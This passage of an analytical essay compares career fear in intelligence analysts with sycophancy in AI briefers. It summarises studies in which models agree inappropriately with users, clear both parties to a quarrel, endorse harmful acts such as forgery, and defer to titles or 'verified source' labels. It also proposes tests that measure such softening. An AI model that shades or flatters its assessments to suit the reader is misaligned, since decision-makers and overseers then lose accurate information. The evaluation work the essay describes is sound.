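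Letting the third analyst say "35 percent" to show that her evidence was encouraging may not solve the problem. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Professional Advice*, experts may send any message they like, but at most two different messages are credible. An expert can credibly communicate which way her information points but not how strong it is. A reader who knows that she wants to appear well informed has good reason to discount a claim of strong evidence.

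### When it pays to stand out

Other rewards push a careerist away from the majority. Suppose the analysts who turn out to be right split the credit equally, and nine colleagues have predicted success. A tenth analyst also puts the chance of success at 75 percent. If she predicts success, she has a 75 percent chance of getting a tenth of the credit, so her expected share is 0.075. If she predicts failure, she has a 25 percent chance of getting all of it, so her expected share is 0.25. She therefore predicts failure, although she thinks success is three times as likely. Her colleagues may mistake this for courage, but she has misreported her evidence as much as an analyst who conforms.

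Intelligence analysts probably face this temptation less often than people at newspapers or investment banks do. Finished intelligence belongs to the agency and many people work on it, so a lone analyst gets little public credit for being right. Her office can still blame her for delaying a paper.

An analyst's existing reputation may also matter. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* presents a model in which people with high reputations conform less, because they trust their own information more and can survive a bad outcome. The paper tests this theory by comparing award-winning stock analysts with runners-up of similar ability, and notes that earlier work had predicted a different effect of reputation. *The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009) similarly describes fund managers with good reputations paying for their own information while those with poor reputations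 copy. On this view, agencies should expect franker papers from their most respected experts.

A strong reputation protects an analyst only if the people judging her value accuracy. A fund manager's future employers do, because they want to make money. A leader who has staked his credibility on a policy may not, and the clearances Gabbard revoked in August 2025 included that of a respected Russia specialist. So a strong reputation may free an analyst to disagree with her colleagues but give her little protection against the leader.

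### Whose approval trains a model

The approval used to train a language model comes from paid raters, ordinary users, or another model that applies written rules. When a model is the judge, training favours the wishes of whoever wrote the rules. The leader who will read an AI briefer's work is seldom one of these people.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta, who found only a weak overall preference for agreement in three datasets, also broke the margins down by type of claim. A margin is the percentage of comparisons in which raters chose the more agreeable answer minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

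| Who chose | All claims | Disputed factual claims | Mistaken moral or personal claims | High-stakes claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd-workers, choosing as if they had written the request | +10.6 | +9.8 | +3.4 | +2.9 |
| Visitors to the Chatbot Arena website | +8.6 | +7.8 | +23.4 | +16.3 |
| Annotators in five countries, in a project on diverse values | +1.5 | +1.1 | −2.3 | +1.8 |

A general taste for flattery would not explain why the groups disagree most about mistaken moral claims. Between low-stakes and high-stakes claims, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points among website visitors but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 among crowd-workers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a website visitor may choose the answer they personally like, while an annotator in a project about values may think harder about what is right.

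Of these categories, disputed factual claims are the closest to an intelligence question. All three margins for them are positive but below 10 points, which is a weak push towards the user's view. The figures depend on an AI grader, which matched the majority of human judges on 92 percent of 299 test items. The researchers did not train a model on the three datasets to see how it would behave.

Raters can also pass on their own opinions to a model. Shapira and colleagues note that a rater may favour whichever answer matches what they already believe. If most raters thought the ally was winning, a model could learn to give every reader an optimistic view of the war's progress, including a minister who had doubts. Career fear rarely has this effect, because few analysts change a judgment to suit the opinions of strangers.

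### A model that backs whoever is speaking

A model can also take opposite sides in the same dispute. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ELEPHANT* using posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers took 1,591 posts whose readers had mostly cleared the narrator and had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other person's point of view. They asked eleven models to say only whether the narrator of each version was at fault. Whatever its morals, a consistent model should clear one narrator and blame the other.

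On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48 percent of the pairs. The rate ranged from 15 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68 percent for the smallest Llama model, and was 22 percent for GPT-5. When the models could answer freely, they accepted both narrators' framing in 76 percent of pairs. The design separates sycophancy from unusual moral views, because a model with unusual views on families or money would still favour the same party whichever one was narrating.

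Flaws in the rewritten stories weaken the result somewhat. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a five-week student project, found that 52 percent of the rewrites had lost important details, and a story that omits the narrator's worst act may deserve a kind verdict. Using only faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 points, but it remained substantial. The project also found that a DeepSeek model that reasons before answering cleared both sides 49 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for one that doesn't.

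These were quarrels between flatmates and relatives, and several of the models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about briefings. The pattern matters more, because an AI briefer that behaved this way could, in separate conversations, encourage both a defence minister who thinks an offensive is succeeding and a foreign minister who thinks it is failing. A careerist analyst would find that hard to do in writing, because both ministers receive the same estimate and she has to choose which one to disappoint.

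Cheng and colleagues also found that raters favoured indirect answers, which hedge or make vague suggestions instead of giving clear guidance. In a random sample of 10,000 pairs from the crowd-worker dataset, 47 percent of the preferred answers were indirect, compared with 41 percent of the rejected ones. The gap is small, but it suggests that a model could learn from raters to use vague wording, such as writing that an offensive "faces challenges".

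### Titles and official sources

People usually flatter those who rank above them. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) treats this as a basic difference between human and AI sycophancy, because advisers and politicians, or employees and supervisors, know their relative positions, while a conversation with an AI model has no recognised hierarchy and the model has no self-interest in the usual sense. However, the text a model receives for a government briefing could show rank, since an agency's instructions may name the reader's office and the documents carry their authors' titles.

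Several studies have tested whether models respond to people's titles. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave eleven models exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine, and added a line in which a person of a stated rank endorsed one of the options. One small DeepSeek model answered 54 percent of the questions in a medical set correctly with no endorsement. Its accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer, and by almost 36 when a board-certified physician did. The model also became more confident in its mistakes. The researchers say that models built to reason were about as easily misled as the others. But the researchers took each model's choice from the probabilities it gave the options instead of letting it write out an answer, so the test probably gave the reasoning models little chance to reason.

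This seems to conflict with *When Truth Is Overridden*, which found that a user's claimed expertise hardly changed how often models agreed. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) attributes the difference to how the researchers presented authority. In the earlier study, users described their own expertise, often in a subject unrelated to the question, and anyone can claim to be a professor. A statement that a board-certified physician holds an opinion on a medical question attributes the opinion to a third person with a recognised title in a relevant subject. By that account, a minister telling an AI briefer "I know this region well" may have little effect, while the sentence "the Defence Minister assesses that the offensive is succeeding" in a document may have a large one.

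Labels on documents can have still larger effects. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions, then repeated them with a note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source". In seven of the eight, the note overturned 45 to 88 percent of the initially correct answers. Hedged notes had the weakest effect. In most of the models, the note had more influence than a user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted both.

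Kumar and Chopra also looked in three of the models for patterns of internal activity linked to each kind of deference. In a Qwen model, removing the pattern linked to sources cut agreement with a wrong source by 70 points and with a wrong user by 17. Removing the pattern linked to users cut agreement with a wrong user by 42 points and with a wrong source by 11. They conclude that a model trained not to defer to users can still defer to a misleading document.

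*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, by contrast, reports that deference to users and deference to other sources rise and fall together across models and draw on overlapping weights. This may be compatible with Kumar and Chopra's results, since each removal in the Qwen model also weakened the other kind of deference a little. The practical disagreement is whether a developer who fixes one kind will also fix the other, and Kumar and Chopra's results suggest that a developer has to test both.

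An AI briefer may lean towards the views of the official with the highest title in its file, or towards the text with the most official label. If the file contains a coordinated estimate, the briefer could defend the agencies' consensus against the minister. If the leader's appointees decide what goes into the file and how to label it, the same deference would favour the leader.

### How a leader's taste could reach the briefer

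A leader's office could train an AI briefer on the approval of its own staff. Staff would rate the briefer's summaries, and an agency or its contractor could use the ratings for fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. The raters' jobs would depend on the leader. An aide who expects the minister to dislike a pessimistic summary may rate a hopeful one higher, and training on such ratings would make the model's summaries more hopeful because of the aide's career fear.

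Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophantic models when the person who writes the request also rates the answers. That person shares any mistake in the request, so an answer that corrects it seems wrong as well as unwelcome. A separate rater may not share the mistake, so the researchers expect independent raters to weaken the bias, but report no experiment that compares the two arrangements.

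Meta's figures loosely support the idea. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, who judge answers to their own questions, had by far the strongest preference for agreement on mistaken moral claims. But crowd-workers preferred agreement by a larger margin across all claims, and the datasets also differ in their questions and instructions. A proper test would take one set of requests, have the askers rate half of the answers and strangers rate the other half, and train a separate model on each set of ratings.

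A leader can also get an agreeable briefer without any training, by choosing one. If officials try three products and keep the one whose summaries they enjoy most, the effect is like using a reward model to pick the highest-scoring of several answers. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, allowing exceptions for national security systems. Buyers could apply such a rule fairly, but they could also treat an unwelcome answer as proof of bias, as an analyst's critics sometimes do. A company that wanted the contract would then have reason to make its model's answers more agreeable to them.

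*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares the apps the public uses with the direct connections programmers use, and notes that companies commonly tune their apps for warmth, supportiveness and rapport. An agency that tests a model through one and deploys it through the other may not get the behaviour it tested.

The quickest way to make a model favour the leader's views is a written instruction. An organisation that deploys a model can place standing text before every conversation, and the leader's staff could add "lead with signs of progress" in a few minutes. That would be direct manipulation in Curlee's sense, except that no analyst is there to refuse. A subtler version describes the reader, his office and his known opinions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate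 agreement in all fourteen models they tested.

### AI briefers in government

Because of these routes, it matters who rates, instructs and tests the tools that governments already use. The AI "coworkers" that the CIA announced in April 2026 are meant to help analysts draft and edit. Each time an analyst accepts one suggested sentence and rejects another, she makes the kind of comparison that developers use for training. If the agency trained the tool on those choices, it would learn from the analysts' softening as well as their expertise. A lead analyst who habitually changed "will very likely fail" to "faces challenges" could train the tool to suggest the milder wording to everyone else.

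Police forces are further along in using models to summarise evidence. In *Will AI Sycophancy Contaminate Law Enforcement?*, Laperruque (2026) describes products that write reports from body-camera footage, pick out leads from case files and summarise evidence for prosecutors. He worries that officers will prefer reports that make them look calm and professional, and that investigators will rely more on summaries that confirm their suspicions. In his account, higher ratings and heavier use then reward the more agreeable systems. This is an opinion article, and he presents distorted reports as a danger to test for but documents no cases.

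His evidence about oversight is firmer. He writes that nobody independently tests Draft One, Axon's report-writing product, and that its design avoids recording which parts of a report officers have edited. He adds that other police technology companies, such as the facial-recognition firm Clearview AI, have resisted independent tests that were critical of their products. An intelligence agency has more reason for secrecy than a police force, so its tools would probably be harder for outsiders to test. Public tests of sycophancy in models mostly use trivia, exam questions and invented users. They can show that a model leans towards the person it is talking to, but an agency would have to run its own tests to learn whether its briefer is also swayed by the minister's known views, the director's title or the staff who rate its drafts.

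## Which pressure is stronger?

### What a fair comparison would measure

To compare the strength of career fear and approval-based training, researchers would give analysts and models the same files and measure the share of unwelcome judgments that each group softened. An independent panel would first have to decide what each file supports, so that honest caution did not count as softening.

The researchers would also need to know how much each group softens its judgments without the pressure being studied, because people and models both hedge out of habit. Suppose analysts soften 30 percent of unwelcome judgments when a minister with known views will see their names on the paper, and 12 percent when nobody will know who wrote it. The fear of being identified would then account for about 18 percentage points. For models, the researchers would compare copies of one system from before and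 after approval-based training.

This would be hard to do with analysts, because nobody's career depends on an experiment, and people who know researchers are looking for softening will probably do less of it. None of the studies below makes this comparison. The human figures come from workplace surveys and stock analysts' careers, while the model figures come from artificial conversations, so human and model percentages can't be ranked against each other.

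### What intelligence analysts report

In ODNI's 2022 survey of people who produce intelligence analysis, 18 percent of respondents said they had experienced "distortion and/or suppression of analysis" in the past year, in violation of the analytic standards. About a quarter of them had experienced it only once or twice, but 30 percent said it happened weekly or monthly, and 6 percent said daily. So roughly one in fifteen of all respondents said they experienced it at least once a month.

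These are shares of people, and a fair comparison needs shares of judgments. The difference is large. Suppose an analyst reaches n unwelcome judgments a year, and each has the same chance s of being distorted, independently of the others. Then:

chance of at least one distortion in a year = 1 − (1 − s)^n

The survey's 18 percent corresponds to an s of about 9 percent if n is 2, 2 percent if n is 10, and 0.4 percent if n is 50. The true pattern is less even, since some respondents encountered distortion every week, but the survey doesn't show how many unwelcome judgments each respondent wrote.

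The question also covered distortion from any cause, including a bad editor, and it probably missed much self-censorship, because an analyst who deletes her own sentence may not consider that distortion. The naval intelligence results include only 125 replies, apparently out of 1,007 people, with a margin of error of 8 percentage points. Analysts with a grievance may have been more likely than others to reply, and frightened analysts less likely.

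Another question dealt more directly with the reader's influence. Of the respondents who rated their experience with the President's Daily Brief, 36 percent called it mixed or unsatisfactory, and ODNI asked those who did to name the main obstacle to good analysis. The most common answer was pressure to reach consensus, at 24 percent. Another 15 percent, or about 5 percent of everyone who rated their experience, named efforts to distort or suppress analysis because of "considerations regarding the consumer", meaning the reader.

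Pressure can be much heavier in one workplace than in others. Central Command runs American military operations in the Middle East, so its analysts assess how their own commanders' campaigns are going. The survey that Lincoln Daily News reported in November 2016 covered about 4,000 analysts and managers across the agencies. Among Central Command's respondents, 40 percent said somebody had tried to distort or suppress their analysis "in the face of persuasive evidence", compared with an average of 13 percent.

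The Intercept, citing the RAND study, puts the Central Command figure at over 65 percent. In the earlier news report, 65 percent is the share of respondents who called politicization an issue, so the higher number probably comes from a follow-up question. The 40 percent figure is safer for attempted distortion, though it counts attempts, and some of those analysts may have refused to change anything.

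Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* quotes a 2026 report by Shane Harris of *The Atlantic* on the annual survey by the CIA's ombudsman for analytic integrity. Harris wrote that the number of employees worried that political influence was undermining objectivity had risen significantly since Donald Trump returned to office. Some respondents described acute pressure to reach preferred outcomes.

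The CIA has not published the results, and Harris relied on several anonymous sources who knew them. The survey was voluntary, he could not establish how many of the thousands of eligible employees had answered, and the quoted passages give no percentages. According to Al Jazeera's *قلق داخل "سي آي إيه" من تسييس التقارير الاستخباراتية في عهد ترمب*, an Arabic account of the same report, most respondents were satisfied with their immediate managers and said these managers still tried to protect independent analysis. The CIA's spokeswoman said the agency remained committed to independent analysis. The survey is evidence that more analysts feel pressure, but it doesn't show how many judgments they have changed.

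### What optimism earned stock analysts

Economists have better data on analysts at brokerage houses, which help people buy and sell shares. These analysts forecast companies' earnings, and their recorded forecasts can be checked against the figures the companies later publish. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) used the records of 12,336 analysts at 619 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000 to test whether optimistic forecasters had better careers.

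They had no data on pay, so they used job moves. Each year they classed the ten most prestigious houses as high-status and the rest as low-status. Moving from a low-status house to a high-status one normally raised an analyst's pay, and the reverse move normally lowered it. For each analyst with at least three years' experience, they calculated how often her forecasts had been higher than the average forecast of the other analysts covering the same company. They then compared the most optimistic tenth with everyone else, holding constant the analysts' accuracy, experience, employer and the number of companies they covered.

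In a typical year, 7.8 percent of experienced analysts at high-status houses moved down. The most optimistic tenth were about 38 percent less likely to move down, which gives them a chance of roughly 5 percent. In a typical year, 2.7 percent of those at low-status houses moved up. The most optimistic were about 90 percent more likely to do so, which also gives roughly 5 percent, so about 19 in 20 of them did not move up in a given year.

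Accuracy also helped careers. The least accurate tenth of analysts were about 62 percent more likely than others to move down. Pessimists did slightly worse than average, but Hong and Kubik could not distinguish the difference from chance. Brokerage houses apparently rewarded unusually optimistic analysts without much punishing unusually pessimistic ones.

The reward for optimism seems to have grown when the employer had more at stake. When analysts covered companies whose shares their own employer had recently brought to market, inaccuracy hurt their careers less and optimism protected them more, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker. During the stock boom of the late 1990s, very inaccurate analysts' extra risk of moving down fell from about 8 percentage points to under 5.

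Hong and Kubik measured how much optimistic forecasts helped analysts' careers, not how far analysts bent their forecasts to get ahead. Some of the optimists presumably believed what they wrote, so we can't get the missing share of softened judgments from their study, even for Wall Street. The study does show that an employer can reward both accuracy and agreeable forecasts, which is a more realistic picture of an intelligence career than one in which only the leader's opinion counts.

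Stock analysts differ from intelligence analysts in other ways too. A brokerage house earns money when optimistic reports sell shares, while an intelligence agency has nothing to sell, though it does want officials to keep reading its work. Stock analysts gained by pleasing, whereas the recent American intelligence cases mostly involve people losing jobs and clearances. A stock analyst who falls out with one house can also try several hundred others, an option an intelligence analyst loses along with her clearance.

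These differences suggest that career pressure could be stronger in intelligence, at least under a leader who punishes people. Events also correct intelligence forecasts less reliably than earnings reports correct stock forecasts. But intelligence analysts have a professional rule against shading their judgments, and many reviewers read each paper.

Hong and Kubik wondered why more stock analysts didn't become optimists, given the rewards. They suggested that conscience held some back, and that a convincing optimistic report takes skill because the analyst has to support the high forecast with a business model and other projections. An intelligence analyst faces the same difficulty when she wants to claim progress, but she can soften a judgment by making it vague, which takes much less work.

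### How often models agree when they should not

For models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta have measured something close to the share of softened judgments. Their measure, inappropriate agreement, is another name for sycophancy and includes challenges that are too weak as well as outright endorsements. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written on behalf of a particular invented person to draw such agreement. When the models had no other information about the user, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 percent (about six messages) for the best model to 47.88 percent for the worst.

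The range is too wide for a single figure to describe how strongly models lean towards their users. An agency's choice of model could matter more than anything it does afterwards. The range also doesn't measure the effect of approval-based training, because the models differ in their data, size and later training, and the researchers did not compare versions of a model with and without approval-based training.

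Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effect of telling a model who is asking by placing a one-paragraph profile of the invented person directly before the message. Inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to a match between the profile and the message.

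The effect weakened when the researchers put 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of unrelated maths, science and programming questions between the profile and the message: the increase over the starting rate was only 2.42 points. Perhaps an AI briefer that reads a long file before the minister's question would be less affected by a description of him at the top. But when the text in between was the person's own earlier conversation, the increase was 3.53 points, so a record of the minister's past chats would probably weaken the effect less.

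The user's manner also mattered. Before the researchers added any profile, the 14 models agreed inappropriately with 34.2 percent of messages from users who signalled little openness to disagreement. The figure was 16.6 percent for users with medium openness and 14.0 percent for the most open. A minister who makes clear that he doesn't want an argument may therefore hear less disagreement from a model, much as he would from an analyst.

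Some of that gap may come from the scoring. The grading model had a label for each user's openness and could use it when judging whether agreement was appropriate. But the researchers found that human raters also preferred validating answers more strongly when the user showed little openness. This fits the idea that models learned the habit from raters, but doesn't prove it.

The messages were written to provoke false agreement, so ordinary requests would probably produce less of it. The researchers say their results measure how sensitive models are within the test, not how often models agree wrongly in real use. A briefing question about a war also differs from an invented person's claim about his own work or morals.

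### Models compared with people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compares model and human answers, but only to requests for personal advice. The 11 models affirmed what the user had done or planned to do 49 percent more often than people who had answered similar requests. The models also endorsed 47 percent of a set of harmful actions, which included lying and forging a signature.

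The size of the gap is slightly unclear. For general advice, people endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time, and the researchers report that models did so 48 percent more. Their chart labels this as a difference from the 39 percent, which could mean that models endorsed about 87 percent of actions. If the 48 percent is relative, the figure would be about 58 percent. The rates also exclude neutral answers, and only 885 of the typical model's answers to the 3,027 advice questions clearly took a side.

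The study's human answers came from popular Reddit replies and professional advice columnists, who had nothing to lose by telling a stranger that he was wrong. The study therefore suggests that models are more agreeable than people with no career at stake, but it doesn't show whether they are more agreeable than an analyst who has just watched a colleague lose a clearance.

The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to learn how flattering answers affect people. In one, 800 participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a model that the researchers had set up either to endorse them or not to. Those who talked to the endorsing model rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in a quarrel.

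Even so, participants rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. In an earlier version of the work, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants in two of the experiments rated the flattering answers about 9 percent higher in quality. That is a small advantage, but a developer who chooses between versions of a model by users' ratings could select for it repeatedly.

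Participants' judgments did not differ significantly depending on whether the researchers told them that an answer came from a person or from an AI. Participants who thought the adviser was objective were swayed more. This could make an agreeable AI briefer more persuasive than an agreeable analyst. A minister may suspect that an analyst is protecting her job and discount her good news, but he has less reason to suspect a machine of ambition. The experiments did not test whether ministers trust a machine more.

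### A few charged questions, or every answer

Career fear and approval-based training also differ in which judgments they soften, and an average can hide this. Suppose a minister's office deals with 100 unwelcome judgments a year, 10 of them on matters on which he has staked his reputation. The table gives invented rates for a frightened analyst, who mostly softens judgments on dangerous subjects, and for a model that softens judgments on every subject at the same rate.

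| | 10 charged judgments | 90 routine judgments | Total softened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 6 (60%) | 1.8 (2%) | 7.8 |
| Model | 1 (10%) | 9 (10%) | 10 |

The model softens more judgments in total, but the analyst softens six times as many of those where the minister has the most to lose by being wrong. A survey or test that reported only totals would make the model look worse than the analyst.

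Evidence from finance supports the analyst's half of the table. *Career concerns of banking analysts* compares an analyst's forecasts for banks that might one day hire her with her forecasts for banks that probably wouldn't. For a possible employer, her first forecast of the year was relatively optimistic and her last relatively pessimistic. The paper reports no such pattern for the other banks. A low final forecast is easy for a bank to beat, which presumably pleases its managers. Because the paper compares each analyst with herself, a cheerful temperament can't explain the result. Analysts with more biased forecasts were also more likely to move to a more reputable bank.

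Career fear also varies from person to person. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced stock analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose them over forecasts that departed from the consensus, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A new intelligence analyst may feel a similar pressure that a more experienced colleague working on the same paper does not.

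Recent firings and revoked clearances in the United States may be spreading the fear more widely. Curlee argues in Lawfare that their lesson "reached every desk", and writes that by mid-2026 the president was calling intelligence that contradicted him "treason". An analyst who can't tell which subject will become dangerous next has a reason to be careful about all of them. She would then soften more routine papers, which would make her pattern more like the model's, but no published figure shows that this has happened.

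The Meta study gives some support to the model's half of the table. The user's profile raised inappropriate agreement by 6.99 points on high-stakes claims and 6.94 points on medium-stakes ones, where stakes meant how consequential the claim was. Career fear would probably produce a larger gap. The study's figures are averages, and the profile had more effect on high-stakes claims in GPT-5.2 and less in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models are less uniform in other respects. They give way more to users who seem closed to disagreement, and reward training should shift them most on questions where their answers already vary.

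On present evidence, career fear is probably the stronger pressure when the leader has shown that he will punish an unwelcome answer. On routine questions, where analysts have little to fear, a weak model may well soften its judgments more than an analyst would. The best models in the Meta test gave way so rarely that they might do better than analysts on both kinds of question if their results carried over to real briefings. The test used invented conversations, so that can't be assumed.

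### A second opinion from another copy

A minister who doubts an analyst can ask another one. If each analyst independently has a 60 percent chance of softening a charged judgment, the chance that three analysts all soften it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent. The minister then has about a 78 percent chance of hearing the unwelcome judgment from at least one of them. Real analysts are less independent, because they fear the same leader and copy each other's forecasts, but they differ in experience, temperament and how much they have to lose.

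Copies of a model have the same weights, so if the minister gives three copies the same question and file, each is equally likely to soften its answer. Their replies differ only because a model usually chooses its words partly at random.

Extra copies of a model help less when the softening depends on the question than when it happens by chance. Suppose a model softens 10 percent of unwelcome judgments. If chance alone decided which ones, three copies would all soften the same judgment only once in a thousand times. If the model instead softened 90 percent of the time on one question in nine and never on the others, the overall rate would still be 10 percent, but all three copies would soften the same judgment about 8 percent of the time, so the extra copies would remove only about a fifth of the problem.

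Following the majority would make softening more likely. On the questions where this model tends to soften, at least two of three copies would do so 97 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for a single copy. A majority of three analysts would soften 65 percent of the time when each analyst alone would soften 60 percent of the time. Hearing the one who disagrees protects the minister, but three copies with a strong shared habit seldom include one.

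Real models fall somewhere between these two invented cases, and an agency could find out where by asking its briefer the same question many times. If the answers hardly vary, consulting more copies adds little except false confidence, because the minister may believe he has heard from three separate advisers.

A model from another company should be a better check, given how far apart the 14 models were at the start. However, adding the user's profile moved all 14 towards agreeing with the user, even though they came from five companies. The second model is therefore most useful if the minister's staff don't give it his profile or his opinion.

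## Which pressure is easier to detect?

A minister who gets the same reassuring answer from three copies of an AI briefer can't tell from the answers alone whether they reflect the evidence or the model's tendencies. A reassuring paper from an analyst poses the same problem. An investigator can look for a witness or a document as evidence of pressure on the analyst, while a tester can ask the model the same question under different conditions and see whether the answer changes.

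### Traces that analysts leave

When a manager presses an analyst to change a paper, at least two people know about it. The analyst can complain, leak or testify years later, as Sam Adams did about Vietnam. Saved drafts may show what the paper originally said, and emails may show why it was changed, as they did in the Tren de Aragua case.

A finished paper can also include a dissent, though this reveals only disagreement that somebody was willing to put in writing. ODNI's *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (2021) includes one by the national intelligence officer for cyber, who assessed that China had taken some steps to undermine President Trump's re-election. The majority judged that Beijing had not tried to affect the result. Avril Haines, President Biden's Director of National Intelligence, declassified the paper with the dissent in it, so a view that suited the previous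 president stayed on the record under his successor.

### The ombudsman's inquiry into election analysis

Barry Zulauf was ODNI's ombudsman for analytic objectivity from 2018 to 2021. During 2020, analysts working on foreign threats to that year's election came to believe that officials were delaying or distorting their work. In *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*, Zulauf (2021) writes that all the analysts who spoke to him had first asked their managers for help, almost all without success. They then went to their own agencies' ombudsmen, and ombudsmen from three agencies came to him. The Senate Intelligence Committee also asked him for a review, and he reported to it in January 2021.

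Zulauf and his deputy interviewed analysts, managers and senior officials, collected emails, and compared officials' public statements with the agencies' formally agreed judgments. This let him reconstruct the history of particular papers. The early drafts of one National Intelligence Council memorandum, published in May 2020, followed the agencies' shared view. A later version opened with what the agencies did not know, which analysts felt "buried the lead". The council's chair at the time had written the new opening and told Zulauf that it was good practice to set out the gaps. Richard Grenell, the acting Director of National Intelligence, then held the draft for weeks. Zulauf concluded that some of the editing appeared to be politically motivated, and he had emails documenting the delay and alluding to political repercussions.

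Zulauf also found pressure in the other direction. Some analysts who studied China seemed reluctant to see their work go forward because they disagreed with the administration's policies. When two national intelligence officers wrote a memorandum giving an alternative view of China's activities, CIA managers pressed officers at the council to withdraw their support for it. Some of those officers were on loan from the CIA and would eventually have to go back, so the request could have frightened them even without a threat. Zulauf concluded that there had been politicization from above and from below. The next day, John Ratcliffe, who had succeeded Grenell, took up the finding of politicization from below, complaining of "undue pressure" on analysts who offered an alternative view, The Washington Times reported.

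ODNI's reviewers had used their normal procedure to check the finished papers from January to October 2020 against the analytic standards, and found no lack of objectivity and no politicization. Zulauf explained that the signs would be in the editing and coordination behind the papers. An agency that inspected only its published work would therefore have missed them. In his later article he writes that surveys and evaluations show politicization to be rare, but evaluations that missed this case are weak evidence of that.

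In his inquiry, Zulauf could establish what changed, roughly when, and over whose objections, but he had to infer most of the motives. Nobody admitted to writing a set of disputed talking points from March 2020, no ODNI official described any edit as political, and Zulauf did not interview Grenell, who had left the office.

Zulauf also needed analysts to take risks. Those who complained were accusing their own managers, and an agency can influence analysts through assignments, travel and performance reviews. Zulauf had a signed resignation letter in his pocket when he told Ratcliffe that he and other leaders had broken the law and the agencies' directives. Ratcliffe let the report go out unchanged.

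Zulauf recommended that managers put their guidance in writing instead of giving spoken instructions such as "ODNI says to do it this way." Curlee proposes that Congress require a written reason for any withdrawal or substantial revision of a finished paper, and require agencies to preserve dissents. Both proposals would leave more evidence for the next inquiry, but only about changes that someone requested.

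### Softening that nobody witnesses

Zulauf could reconstruct the May memorandum because analysts had written the stronger version and objected when it changed. An analyst who expects trouble may never write that version. In that case, there is no earlier draft or email to find, and no manager who remembers asking for anything.

The analyst's own account of whether she gave in to pressure may be unreliable. Even an honest analyst moves towards a minister's opinion, because it is evidence. In the earlier example, the analyst paid to match him had evidence of −2 and reported +0.2 after his hopeful remark. An honest analyst who heard the same remark and had evidence of exactly 0 would also report +0.2. A reviewer could tell the two reports apart only with a record of what each analyst thought before hearing the remark, and most analysts don't keep one. The first analyst may sincerely remember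 finding the minister persuasive.

An agency could test for career fear by telling some analysts that the minister is hopeful and others that he is gloomy. It would have to mislead its own staff and find dozens of specialists who could work on the same file. Even then, it would learn about the group but not about any one analyst, because an analyst given both versions would recognise the question and remember the first opinion.

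### Asking a model with opposite views

A tester can ask a language model the same question hundreds of times and change only the opinion attached to it, because a new conversation contains nothing from the previous one unless the product has a memory feature.

Suppose an agency has a file of reports on the allied offensive, and an independent panel has agreed that they point to failure. The tester gives the file to an AI briefer and requests an assessment, using three versions of the request. In the first, the minister expresses no view. In the second, he says he thinks the allies are breaking through, and in the third, he says he thinks they are failing. The tester runs each version 100 times and counts how many answers call failure likely. The numbers here are invented.

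| What the minister says before asking | Answers that call failure likely |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 of 100 |
| "I think they're breaking through" | 50 of 100 |
| "I think they're failing" | 92 of 100 |

The minister's opinion shifts the answer by 42 percentage points, from 50% to 92%. A hopeful minister hears the unwelcome judgment 30 points less often than one who says nothing. Some of the difference could be chance, because a model chooses its words partly at random. With 100 answers to each version, the margin of error on the 42-point shift is about 11 points. With ten, it would be about 35 points, and the test would show very little. Measuring a shift to within 3 points takes roughly 2,100 answers per version when a model gives each answer about half the time.

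One file isn't enough, since a model may keep its assessment of one war and change its assessment of another to suit the minister. The count should also record the probability each answer conveys. A model that moves from "very likely" to "likely" when the minister is hopeful has softened its judgment, but both answers would count as calling failure likely.

The tester also has to separate softening from reasonable attention to the minister's opinion. A fourth version could tell the model that the minister formed his view before any of the reports arrived and has seen no other evidence. His opinion then carries no information about the offensive, so a good briefer should answer as if the minister had said nothing, and any remaining shift is a fault.

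But the test can't reveal a slant that doesn't depend on the user. If raters who expected an allied victory had taught the model to be optimistic, it might call success likely in all three versions, and the shift would be zero. Only the panel's judgment of what the file supports could reveal that slant.

A developer can also test the incentive before it affects the briefer. It can write pairs of summaries that differ only in the central sentence, with "will very likely fail" in one and "faces challenges" in the other, and have the reward model score them. If the vaguer summary often scores higher, training on those scores will tend to make the briefer vaguer. An agency has no comparable way to test what its managers really prefer.

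Developers can also compare versions of a model from before and after reward training. If the minister's opinion shifted the answers by 12 points before and 42 points after, the training added 30 points. An agency can't make this comparison for an analyst because it has no copy of her from before she joined.

### Who can run the tests

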